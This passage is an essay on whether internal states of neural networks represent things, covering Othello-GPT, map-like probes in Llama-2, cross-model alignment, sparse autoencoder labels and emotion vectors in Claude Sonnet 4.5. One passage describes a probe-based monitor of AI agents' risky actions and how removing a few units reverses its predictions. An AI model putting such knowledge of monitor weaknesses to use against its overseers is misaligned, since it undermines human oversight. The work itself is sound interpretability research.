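To apply teleosemantics, we also need to know what function the activations have. Othello-GPT has no ancestors, but Shea's theory allows functions to come from learning with feedback. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the actual next moves and adjusts the weights slightly so that the network gives those moves a higher probability. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models is similar enough to evolution to satisfy theories that require a history of selection.

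Millikan's distinction between producers and consumers fits the network fairly well. Earlier layers produce a pattern of activations, and later layers use it to predict moves. The later layers could do this well only because the pattern corresponded to who held each square, so training preserved weights that maintained the correspondence. If an experimenter edits the activations to indicate a black disc where there is a white one, the edited pattern is an error for the same reason as the flash of light someone sees when they press on their eye.

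Training rewarded the network only for predicting moves, but tracking the board can still have a function because it contributed to better predictions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood for a similar reason: pumping contributed to survival, even though natural selection doesn't reward it for its own sake.

The objection does show why finding a property with a probe isn't enough to establish representation. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiments, probes could predict a property that had been useless throughout training. Such information is present, like the heart's thumping, but training didn't preserve the activations because of it. Even evidence that a network now uses some information doesn't prove that training favoured it for that use, though that inference is reasonable for Othello-GPT, which was trained on only one task.

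Harding notes that developers usually train a language model to predict text and then train it again with different goals. Users can also teach it a new task through examples in a prompt, without changing its weights, but it isn't clear whether this kind of learning can give a state a new function. She adds that selection occurs among whole models, since less successful ones soon fall out of use.

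Networks also make Swampman less far-fetched. Nanda and colleagues used the Othello-GPT weights that Li and colleagues had released instead of training their own. A teleosemanticist can say that the copy inherited its functions, because its weights result from what worked in the original. If someone had typed the same millions of numbers by chance, the new network would make the same predictions, and the same edits would change them in the same way. On a strictly historical theory, though, its activations would represent nothing.

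### A model of the data or of the world

Li and colleagues described Othello-GPT as having an internal "world model", a term that people use in many ways. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition that separates the world from the data a network receives about it. In Othello, the world is a game in progress and the data are a list of moves. An activation pattern contains a world model if:

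φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

On the right, α turns the state of the world, w, into data, f is the part of the network that turns the data into activations, and g is a probe that reads the activations. On the left, φ describes the world directly, for example by listing who holds each square. The two sides must agree at least approximately, and both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise, one could find a "world model" in almost any network by using a probe complex enough to compute the description itself.

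Three further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if an equally simple probe couldn't read it from the data. It is "emergent" only if such a probe couldn't read it from the network's output, since otherwise the task would more or less require it. And it is "causal" if it determines some aspect of what the network does. Correct predictions aren't enough for a program to qualify, even if it predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a stored table.

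The condition on learning is stricter than it looks. Simple word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of some geographical facts, so if a probe finds geography inside a language model, the model may have done little more than preserve a pattern in its data. Similarly, Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that a linear function of the moves in Othello is enough to tell whether a square is occupied, because a disc stays on the board once placed. By the 2025 definition, with linear probes, Othello-GPT's record of which squares are empty is therefore not "learned". Its record of who holds each occupied square is a much better candidate, but even that only partly explains its predictions, because the network seems to use shortcuts late in the game.

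The definition doesn't require the network to go beyond its data in the way that Burge thinks perception must. A retinal image is compatible with many different heights for the person seen, but a complete list of Othello moves is compatible with only one board. On a strict reading of Burge, working out the board from the moves would be "computation without representation", however complicated the calculation. Someone who thinks the network represents the board could reply that many different lists of moves leave the same player holding a given square, and that it is hard to say what those lists have in common without mentioning the board. Schulte made a similar argument about the many retinal images that a single worm can produce in a toad's eye.

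But in this case, "the board" may not be a physical object. A program generated the 20 million random games without using one. The championship games were played on real boards, but even there the moves and rules alone determine which squares the network should treat as black or white. If someone knocked a disc off a tournament board and the list of moves didn't mention it, Othello-GPT would still be right about the game even though it was wrong about the physical board, and nothing in its training makes the physical board what it was supposed to represent.

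The difference between world and data is greater in another example from the 2025 paper. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the unit at one value made the network generate positive text, and fixing it at another made the text negative. On the 2025 definition, the unit can count as a model of the writer's feelings. But someone may be paid to praise a blender they hate. If the unit then indicates a positive review, it matches the text but not the writer's feelings. Changing the text by changing the unit doesn't show whether the unit represents the sentiment of the text or the feelings of the writer.

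## Maps of the world in language models: whether matching structure fixes content

Larger language models learn about places from text, yet researchers can plot a recognisable map of the world from their activations. This raises the same doubt as the unit that tracked Amazon reviews did, since the activations may represent places or only the ways people write about them.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, plotted such a map from Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, saved the activations at the end of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for dates, including the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. They then scored the probes on names left out of the training:

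R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time. For the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 on places around the world and 0.84 on years of death, but only 0.36 on places within New York City. More complex probes did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the activations indicated only which country a place is in but not, for example, that Portugal is next to Spain, a probe could still learn each country's position during training and put every place at the centre of its country. To check, they trained probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. Normally, about 7 percent of the predictions for other places were closer to a place's true location than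 its own prediction was. This rose to 16 percent for the missing countries, while chance would give 50 percent. The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model itself had learned some of the layout.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gives a reason to be less impressed by the scores. A predictor that is given only a place's country and returns that country's average position scores about 0.96. Barenholtz also repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers summarising which words tend to appear near each other. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name gave scores of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79, compared with about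 0.9 for the smallest Llama-2 model on the same places. Spelling was one clue to location in the word vectors, since the vectors for eastern place names tended to be closer to those for British forms such as "learnt" and "centred".

Llama-2 was still more precise. Half its predictions fell within about 760 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,450 kilometres for the article vectors, which also had the advantage of being matched to the right place in advance. Barenholtz concludes that being able to read coordinates from language models' activations isn't enough to show that they have maps, but doesn't conclude that they have none.

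*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the layout to text, in which how often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between the places. The match between the activations and the world is therefore not accidental, but it comes about through a match between the world and text.

### When a match becomes a map

According to structural theories of content, a map represents a city partly because relations among the marks on the map mirror relations among the places. The two sets of relations need not be of the same kind. Williams (2025) gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other,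 so the strength of a connection can mirror how close two places are. Several models of route planning propose that the brain uses these connections to find a short route before the animal sets off.

The standard objection is that such matches are far too easy to find. If we pair any five books of different heights with any five cities of different populations, matching the tallest book to the largest city and so on down, the order of the books mirrors the order of the cities. The same books can be paired with any five mountains of different heights in the same way, but they don't represent the cities or the mountains.

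Defenders of structural theories reply that a match counts only if the system exploits it. Williams divides this into two conditions. Causal sensitivity requires that the relations among the internal states affect what the system does. If neurons varied in colour, their colours might mirror something in the environment, but no process in the brain would respond to those differences. Success relevance requires that the system does well at its task because its internal structure matches what it is supposed to represent. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. Researchers can test both conditions without knowing whether the system is conscious.

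### Whether the model uses its map

There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activation tracked when songs, films and books came out. They gave the model a work's title and creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed this unit at different values. This could change the decade the model predicted for the one song, one film and one book they tried.

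Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, gave GPT-Neo, a smaller language model, the name of a city followed by "is located in the country of" and edited the activations for the name partway through the network. When the edit moved a probe's estimate of the city's coordinates away from the true ones, the model almost never named the right country. When the edit moved the estimate towards the true coordinates, accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points, which they suggest is because the model was already doing about as well as it could.

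The drop is hard to interpret because a large enough change to the activations might ruin the answer even if the model had no map. In a more specific test, they moved the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier to read the country from the model's last layer. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil went up and its score for Japan went down, but not by enough to change its answer.

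Later studies differ in whether they show that a model uses the structure found inside it. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports that moving activations along a single direction has fine-grained effects on the numbers a model gives for an entity's numeric properties. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), probes read the coordinates of Manhattan intersections from a trained network with a score of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained one, but the researchers did not show that the network uses these coordinates. They did find that it uses another kind of spatial information, which they call a goal compass.

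Most of these experiments change one state at a time, whereas a structural theory needs the relations between states to matter. Williams finds a more suitable example in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models name capital cities. At certain layers, the network adds a list of numbers to its activations, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list when the model was about to answer "China" could produce "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, but where it worked, the model seems to rely on a relation between the activations for a country and those for its capital that is shared by many countries.

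### The world or the words

Success relevance is harder to establish for a system that processes only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the word "coconut" to the object. They think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

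Williams accepts that the difficulty is real and asks what counts as success for such a model. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard and most still write "Warsaw". The answer "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the next word. Following Shea, Williams looks to the model's training to decide which task it has. Initial training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the sentence is true. Developers often then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Raters can mark an answer down for being false, so this second stage can give a model the task of getting facts right.

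A model whose only task is prediction might do it by representing the world, much as Othello-GPT apparently tracks the board to predict moves. Or it might rely directly on patterns among words. Williams proposes testing this where the structure of the world differs from the structure of word patterns. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney". Researchers could edit a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which edit improves its performance more.

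Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment but tested only the match with real geography. They also counted answers as correct if they were true. Their models had not been trained on human ratings, so by Williams's standard they should have measured how well the models predicted text. Williams concludes that a text-only model could in principle represent the world, and that the evidence so far is suggestive but doesn't settle whether any model does.

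Human ratings may also link a model to the world more weakly than this argument needs. If raters wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will reward a model for saying so. One could then say that training favoured answers that raters accept, and that truth mattered only when the raters knew it. The case for real-world content is stronger if raters check their facts, because the actual capital then helps determine which answers they reward.

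### When two models agree

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compare models with each other rather than with the world. They argue that as models become more capable, their activations organise inputs in increasingly similar ways, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. They think this is because pictures and text both come from the same reality, and that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of it. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things.

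Researchers compare two models by checking whether items with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. They can't compare the activations number by number, because one model may have 1,000 numbers per layer and the other 4,000. Suppose we give a vision model photographs of a lake, a river and a bicycle, and give a language model their captions. Suppose also that the vision model's activations are (3, 1) for the lake, (2, 2) for the river and (−1, 3) for the bicycle, and that the language model's, in the same order, are (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1). To measure how similar two items are in a model, we multiply their activations position by position and add up the results. In the vision model, the lake and the river score 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8.

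| Pair | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lake and river | 8 | 4 |
| River and bicycle | 4 | 1 |
| Lake and bicycle | 0 | 2 |

In both models, the lake and the river are each other's nearest neighbours. The bicycle's nearest neighbour is the river in the vision model but the lake in the language model. The nearest neighbours match for two of the three items, so the models' alignment is 0.67. With more items, one can compare, for example, each item's ten nearest neighbours and average the overlap.

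Huh and colleagues used this measure on 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly. Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned better with vision models. Longer and more detailed captions increased the alignment too, as expected if alignment depends on how much the pictures and text have in common. But the highest score between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain.

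They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Certain learning methods lead to activations f whose similarity reflects how often two observations, a and b, occur together:

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do. Models trained on pictures and models trained on descriptions should then learn the same similarities. The argument applies only loosely to real models, because real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to show in a photograph. Even in the ideal case, the models share a record of which things occur together, which Barenholtz's word vectors also capture.

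### Correcting for chance

Two models can also look alike by chance. In the example with three items, random guessing would give an average alignment of 0.5, so 0.67 is much less impressive. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways chance raises the scores of larger models. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities across all items, and their chance scores rise with the number of activations in each layer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for models with 24 and 32 layers is the best of 768 scores.

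To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores to expect when there is no real relationship. They set a threshold, τ, that chance exceeds at most 5 percent of the time, and rescale the original score, s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

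For instance, a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and alignment no longer increased systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. There was much less to correct in that measure, because with 1,024 items and ten neighbours, chance gives a single pair of layers an alignment of only about 0.01. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

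The dispute continues. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the overall arrangement of items, but weakens when the test requires distances to match more strictly. This weakening need not be a problem for a structural theorist. A subway diagram distorts distances but still represents the network, because passengers rely on it for the order of the stations and the connections between lines.

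### What agreement leaves open

Landau and Keren argue that no degree of similarity between models could establish what either of them represents. They extend the disjunction problem from single states to whole patterns of similarity. Two models may both put lakes near rivers because lakes and rivers are alike, because photographs of them are alike and their captions share words, or because of some mixture of these. The similarity scores would be the same in each case. They would also be the same if both models made the same mistake, so we can't use them to identify which states are errors. Landau and Keren think the evidence so far is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

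Landau and Keren take the results from Gröger and colleagues as a sign that this problem has practical consequences. But the correction for chance deals with a different problem. It can show that two models organise their inputs alike, but that leaves open what their activations are about. To answer that question, Landau and Keren recommend studying what the activations do in particular tasks and how later parts of the network use them. They doubt that it makes sense to ask what a model represents apart from any task.

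A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that the lake is the obvious thing for a photograph and a caption to have in common. This resembles Dretske's argument about the rat that can detect a snake by sight or by sound. But in his argument either sense can produce the same internal state, whereas the vision model and the language model have separate states, each produced by only one kind of input. A single model that used the same internal state for pictures and descriptions of lakes would fit the argument better, provided that later layers relied on that state in both cases.

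## Labels on sparse autoencoder features: what a name for an activation claims

To find board squares in Othello-GPT or coordinates in Llama-2, researchers chose a property and then trained a probe to detect it. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a model's activations into thousands of units without anyone deciding beforehand what they should stand for, and researchers name the units afterwards.

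Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a language model's own units are hard to name. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single unit often responds strongly to several things that people see as unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network encodes more properties than it has units and so has to spread each property across many units.

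### From activations to a few active units

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations from one part of a language model. Its encoder turns the list of activations, h, into a much longer list, z. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from z:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that training adjusts, and σ is a function that sets many values to zero. Each entry in z is the activation of one dictionary unit. Training tries to make the following quantity small:

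‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which penalizes activating many units, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild (3, 4) exactly if the first two units have the values 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. It can also do so if the third unit alone has the value 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the solution with one active unit. Some newer sparse autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest values, or give each unit a threshold it must exceed.

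Each dictionary unit picks out a direction in the language model's activations and is not itself a part of the model. The training objective does not refer to meaning. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that very different dictionaries can score about equally well on this objective. A dictionary that reconstructs the activations accurately may therefore not correspond to any unique set of concepts in the model.

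### How a unit gets its name

Dictionaries can have tens of thousands or millions of units, so researchers usually ask a language model to write the labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) describes giving a model ten phrases that activate a unit and ten that don't, and asking what the first ten have in common. Many other researchers start with the texts that activate the unit most. To score a label, they ask a model to predict from the label alone how active the unit will be on new texts. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations.

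Several labels can fit the same examples. Imagine a unit that responds most strongly to these sentences:

- The nurse cleaned the cut on his hand.
- A surgeon closed the wound in her leg.
- The medic bandaged the boy's bleeding foot.

"Medical workers", "injuries" and "parts of the body" all fit, but they lead to different predictions about other sentences.

| New sentence | "Medical workers" | "Injuries" | "Parts of the body" |
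|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse parked outside the bank. | Active | Silent | Silent |
| The storm injured six people. | Silent | Active | Silent |
| She wore a ring on her left hand. | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Die Krankenschwester reinigte die Schnittwunde an seiner Hand. | Active | Active | Active |

The last sentence is a German translation of the first example. If the unit responds only to English, all three labels lead to the wrong prediction, and a test using only English sentences would not reveal the error. A high score therefore supports a label only for the kinds of text tested. Joshi and colleagues also cite evidence that labels can score well even on random structure.

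### Two meanings of "feature"

When researchers call a dictionary unit a "feature", the word can mean either a vehicle (what does the representing) or a content (what is represented), and published definitions differ. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for content, defining a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, which is a vehicle. Jiang and colleagues separate the two by calling the units "latents" and the concepts "features".

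The ambiguity matters when researchers count features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe how the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries of different sizes on one of its models. A dictionary with a million units had one San Francisco feature, one with 4 million had two, and one with 34 million had eleven. If features are contents, the largest dictionary seems to have revealed ten more things that the model represents about San Francisco. If they are vehicles, the number may depend more on the dictionary than on the model, which was the same each time. Williams and colleagues doubt that one division must be correct. For example, a coarse one might be best for controlling what a model writes, and a finer one for detecting deception.

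Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to have a causal bearing on it. By their definition, someone who calls a unit "the coffee feature" is also claiming that it affects what the model does with coffee, even if nobody has tested this.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

The label "mice" doesn't mention a language, so a reader would expect the unit to respond to mentions of mice in any language the model handles well. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested such expectations using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts text from one alphabet to the other without changing the words or their meaning.

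Karne took 300 English sentences from news, educational and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. The Serbian was in both scripts, so each sentence had four versions. For each version, Karne added a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and sometimes corrected, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne then ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and recorded which dictionary units were active at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text.

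To compare two texts, Karne divided the number of units active on both, A ∩ B, by the number active on at least one, A ∪ B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two texts activate 20 units each and have 11 of them in common, the overlap is 11/29, or about 0.38.

The average overlap between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it was 0.39, although they differed in language, script and wording, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Overlap for the paraphrase pairs peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. When only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, the average was 0.73.

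Karne then tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of dictionary units. The test covered units that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a subject rather than, say, punctuation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which such a unit was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
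|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1 percent, about four times the rate for English. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Serbian because Karne chose the units for being active on English and Russian, so Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper limit. The gap between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, and Karne suspects that it comes from the training data, since Serbian makes up less than 0.3 percent of web pages and most Serbian text online seems to be in Latin letters.

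The percentages in the table measure the units, not the labels. Karne got nearly the same results without using the labels to select units. The labels matter because they shape what people expect a unit to do. One unit labeled "mice" was active on three versions of a sentence about diabetic mice but inactive on the Cyrillic version, which nobody could have guessed from the label.

Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. The labels fitted the units' strongest examples at least partly in 92 percent of cases, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58 percent of the missed sentences. In the rest, the unit's inactivity in Serbian fits the label, and its activity in English and Russian needs explaining. For example, a unit labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. A label can therefore be too broad, because it omits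 limits of language and script, and also too narrow, because it omits other things that activate the unit.

At layer 53, the units were silent on 96 percent of unrelated sentences in Serbian Cyrillic but on only 35 percent of matching ones, so their activity still carried information about what a sentence meant. A unit's silence on a matching sentence doesn't show that the model had lost the meaning, because, as Karne mentions, a more general unit may have been active instead.

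It is harder to say whether a miss is an error. The unit didn't activate on the Cyrillic sentence, which is an error if it represents mice but correct if it represents mice in familiar scripts. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and more records of which sentences activate the unit won't solve it.

### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Anthropic's main results using a small public version of Llama 3.1 and a public dictionary of about 32,000 units for each layer, and they reproduced the basic ones. A unit in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee words in German and Japanese. The more relevant a sentence was to coffee, the more active the unit became. When the researchers strengthened the unit, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of its usual margarita.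 Some units for less concrete things, such as regret and mourning, also behaved as their labels suggested.

Other labels did much worse. A unit in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". One for "Morocco" responded to "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded to exposure in photography. A unit for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate on "cup of poison". One for climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens.

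The researchers suppressed the "coff" unit and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". If they had tested only sentences about coffee, "coffee" would presumably have disappeared, and they might have concluded that the label "coffee" was right. Steering can show that a unit affects the output, but it can show which label is right only if someone tests sentences for which the labels predict different results.

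Ronge and colleagues think units like this undermine the method's promise of finding human concepts rather than strings of letters. Their complaint is reasonable if it is about how easily people can interpret the units, but it doesn't show that the unit represents nothing. A system that produces text might well need a state that stands for a string of letters.

Units with similar labels could behave differently, and the differences between their labels didn't reliably predict which unit would respond most strongly. Layer 18 had five units with labels about coffee, and the researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. After they rescaled the activations, the unit with the matching label responded most strongly to only two of the five sets. Steering could also be erratic. Slightly strengthening a tennis unit changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and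 only a stronger setting produced tennis.

These examples are selected, so we can't infer from them what share of labels fail. Karne's hand check suggests that most labels fit a unit's strongest examples, at least in one model and by one person's judgement. But the label "references to coffee" could pass the same check if the "coff" unit's strongest examples all happened to be about coffee.

### Labels as working hypotheses

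Researchers at Anthropic have suggested treating automatic labels only as hypotheses about what units correspond to. Such hypotheses can be useful even if they are often wrong, as long as someone tests them before relying on them.

Jiang and colleagues used labels this way to compare the answers that Grok-4, a model from xAI, and nine other models gave to the same prompts. They looked for units that were active on more of Grok-4's answers and generated new labels for the 200 with the largest differences. A language model turned these labels into a short list of possible differences between the models, and another checked the answers for each one. One confirmed difference was that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than the others. Finding differences this way cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model compare the answers directly. A bad label does little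 harm here because the final claim is about the answers, which anyone can read, and doesn't depend on what the unit represents in the model that processed them.

The accuracy of labels matters more when the claim is about the model's own workings. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor for AI agents, which are models that take actions such as looking up financial data. Before each action, a probe applied to dictionary units predicts whether the agent needs an outside tool, and a second probe predicts how risky the action is. Tatsat and Shater label a few of the most important units but call the labels "brief interpretability anchors", and they use Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check.

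This caution seems justified. One of the most important units for predicting risk was labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges", and an auditor couldn't tell from the label whether the monitor had picked up an odd cue or the label was wrong. But caution also weakens the case for using dictionary units. In one of the two models Tatsat and Shater studied, a probe on the raw activations was right about whether a tool was needed 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for the probe on dictionary units. They accept the lower accuracy because people can inspect the units, but that advantage shrinks if people can't rely on the labels.

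They also caution that their experiments show which units the monitor depends on, and that the agent may not depend on the same units when it decides what to do. In the same model, removing the ten highest-ranked units reversed the monitor's prediction in 4 cases out of 10.

### Four claims a label might make

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models by the evidence they require. Observation can show that two things occur together, and intervention can show that changing one changes the other. A stronger, counterfactual claim is that the output for a particular input would have been different if the activation had been different. They place automatic labels at the lowest level, because a good label predicts when a unit will be active but doesn't show what the unit does. In a pilot study of 50 papers, they found that readers could interpret about half of the 186 claims as stronger than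 the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

Their levels concern causes, and representation needs something more. It may be true of a particular shot that the gun would not have fired if the firing pin had stayed still, but the pin doesn't represent the trigger. For labels, it helps to separate four claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. **The unit fires on X.** A few examples can establish this. It is presumably true of the climate-change unit, which is active on almost everything.
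2. **It carries information about X.** The unit's activity must also make X more or less likely. Suppose 1 percent of tokens concerned climate change and the climate-change unit fired on every one of them. Its firing would raise the probability that a token concerned climate change only from 1 percent to about 1.03 percent.
3. **The system uses it as X.** Changing the activity must change the output in the way one would expect for X and not for some rival, as the edits to Othello-GPT's board did. Llama seems to use the "coff" unit's direction as a string of letters, not as coffee.
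4. **It represents X.** There must also be a reason to count some of the activity as mistaken about X. Firing on "coffin" is a mistake if the direction has the function of tracking coffee, but correct if its function is to track letters.

A label that scores well on new texts, including texts without X, supports the second claim. The third requires experiments on the model itself. The fourth also requires evidence of what training shaped the direction to do, which none of these studies provides for coffee. The same limits apply to a label such as "sadness", although readers may be quicker to assume the fourth claim in that case.

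## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5: mental words for internal states

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic described directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that they had named after 171 emotions, such as fear, gratitude and desperation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they argue that these "emotion vectors" represent emotion concepts, which is a claim about content. They also write that the model exhibits "functional emotions", which sounds more like a claim about the model's state.

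### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues chose the 171 emotion words before looking for the matching vectors, whereas researchers who use sparse autoencoders find units first and label them afterwards. For each word, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a grandmother's engagement ring that turns up in a pawn shop. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through what the character did, said and noticed.

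The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e starts as a difference between two averages:

vₑ = mₑ − m

Here mₑ is the average activation over the stories for that emotion, and m is the average across all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Some influences unrelated to emotion remained, so the researchers also recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. They took the directions in which these activations varied most, enough to account for half the variation, and removed the components along those directions from every emotion vector.

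Suppose a layer had only three activations, averaging (6, 3, 5) for stories about fear and (4, 3, 4) across all emotions. The difference is (2, 0, 1). If neutral dialogues differed from one another mainly in the third number, researchers would set that number to zero, leaving (2, 0, 0) as the vector for "afraid". They can then measure how strongly any new text activates the vector.

On documents unrelated to the stories, each vector was most active in passages that illustrated its emotion. But a vector for "afraid" could pass this test by responding to frightening words. To check, the researchers changed only the dose in a message where a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

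In another version, the user feels great, is no longer in pain and wants help getting more Tylenol. The early layers showed no systematic difference between doses of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The model had evidently combined the number with the rest of the message.

This rules out a simple response to words, but it doesn't show that the vector represents fear. The user with the dangerous dose isn't afraid, so the vector might represent danger, or the alarm a listener would feel. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises a similar possibility in its title, that vectors like these track situations. Fear and danger usually occur together in stories, so the method for building the vectors can't easily separate them.

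Part of the answer may be that the vectors reflect the emotional content of the coming reply. In a test with eight other messages, their activity just before the reply predicted its emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87) than their activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

### Bliss, hostility and preference

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They described 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, covering every pair in both orders (4,032 questions). From the answers they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

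They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded how strongly each vector activated on the words describing that activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

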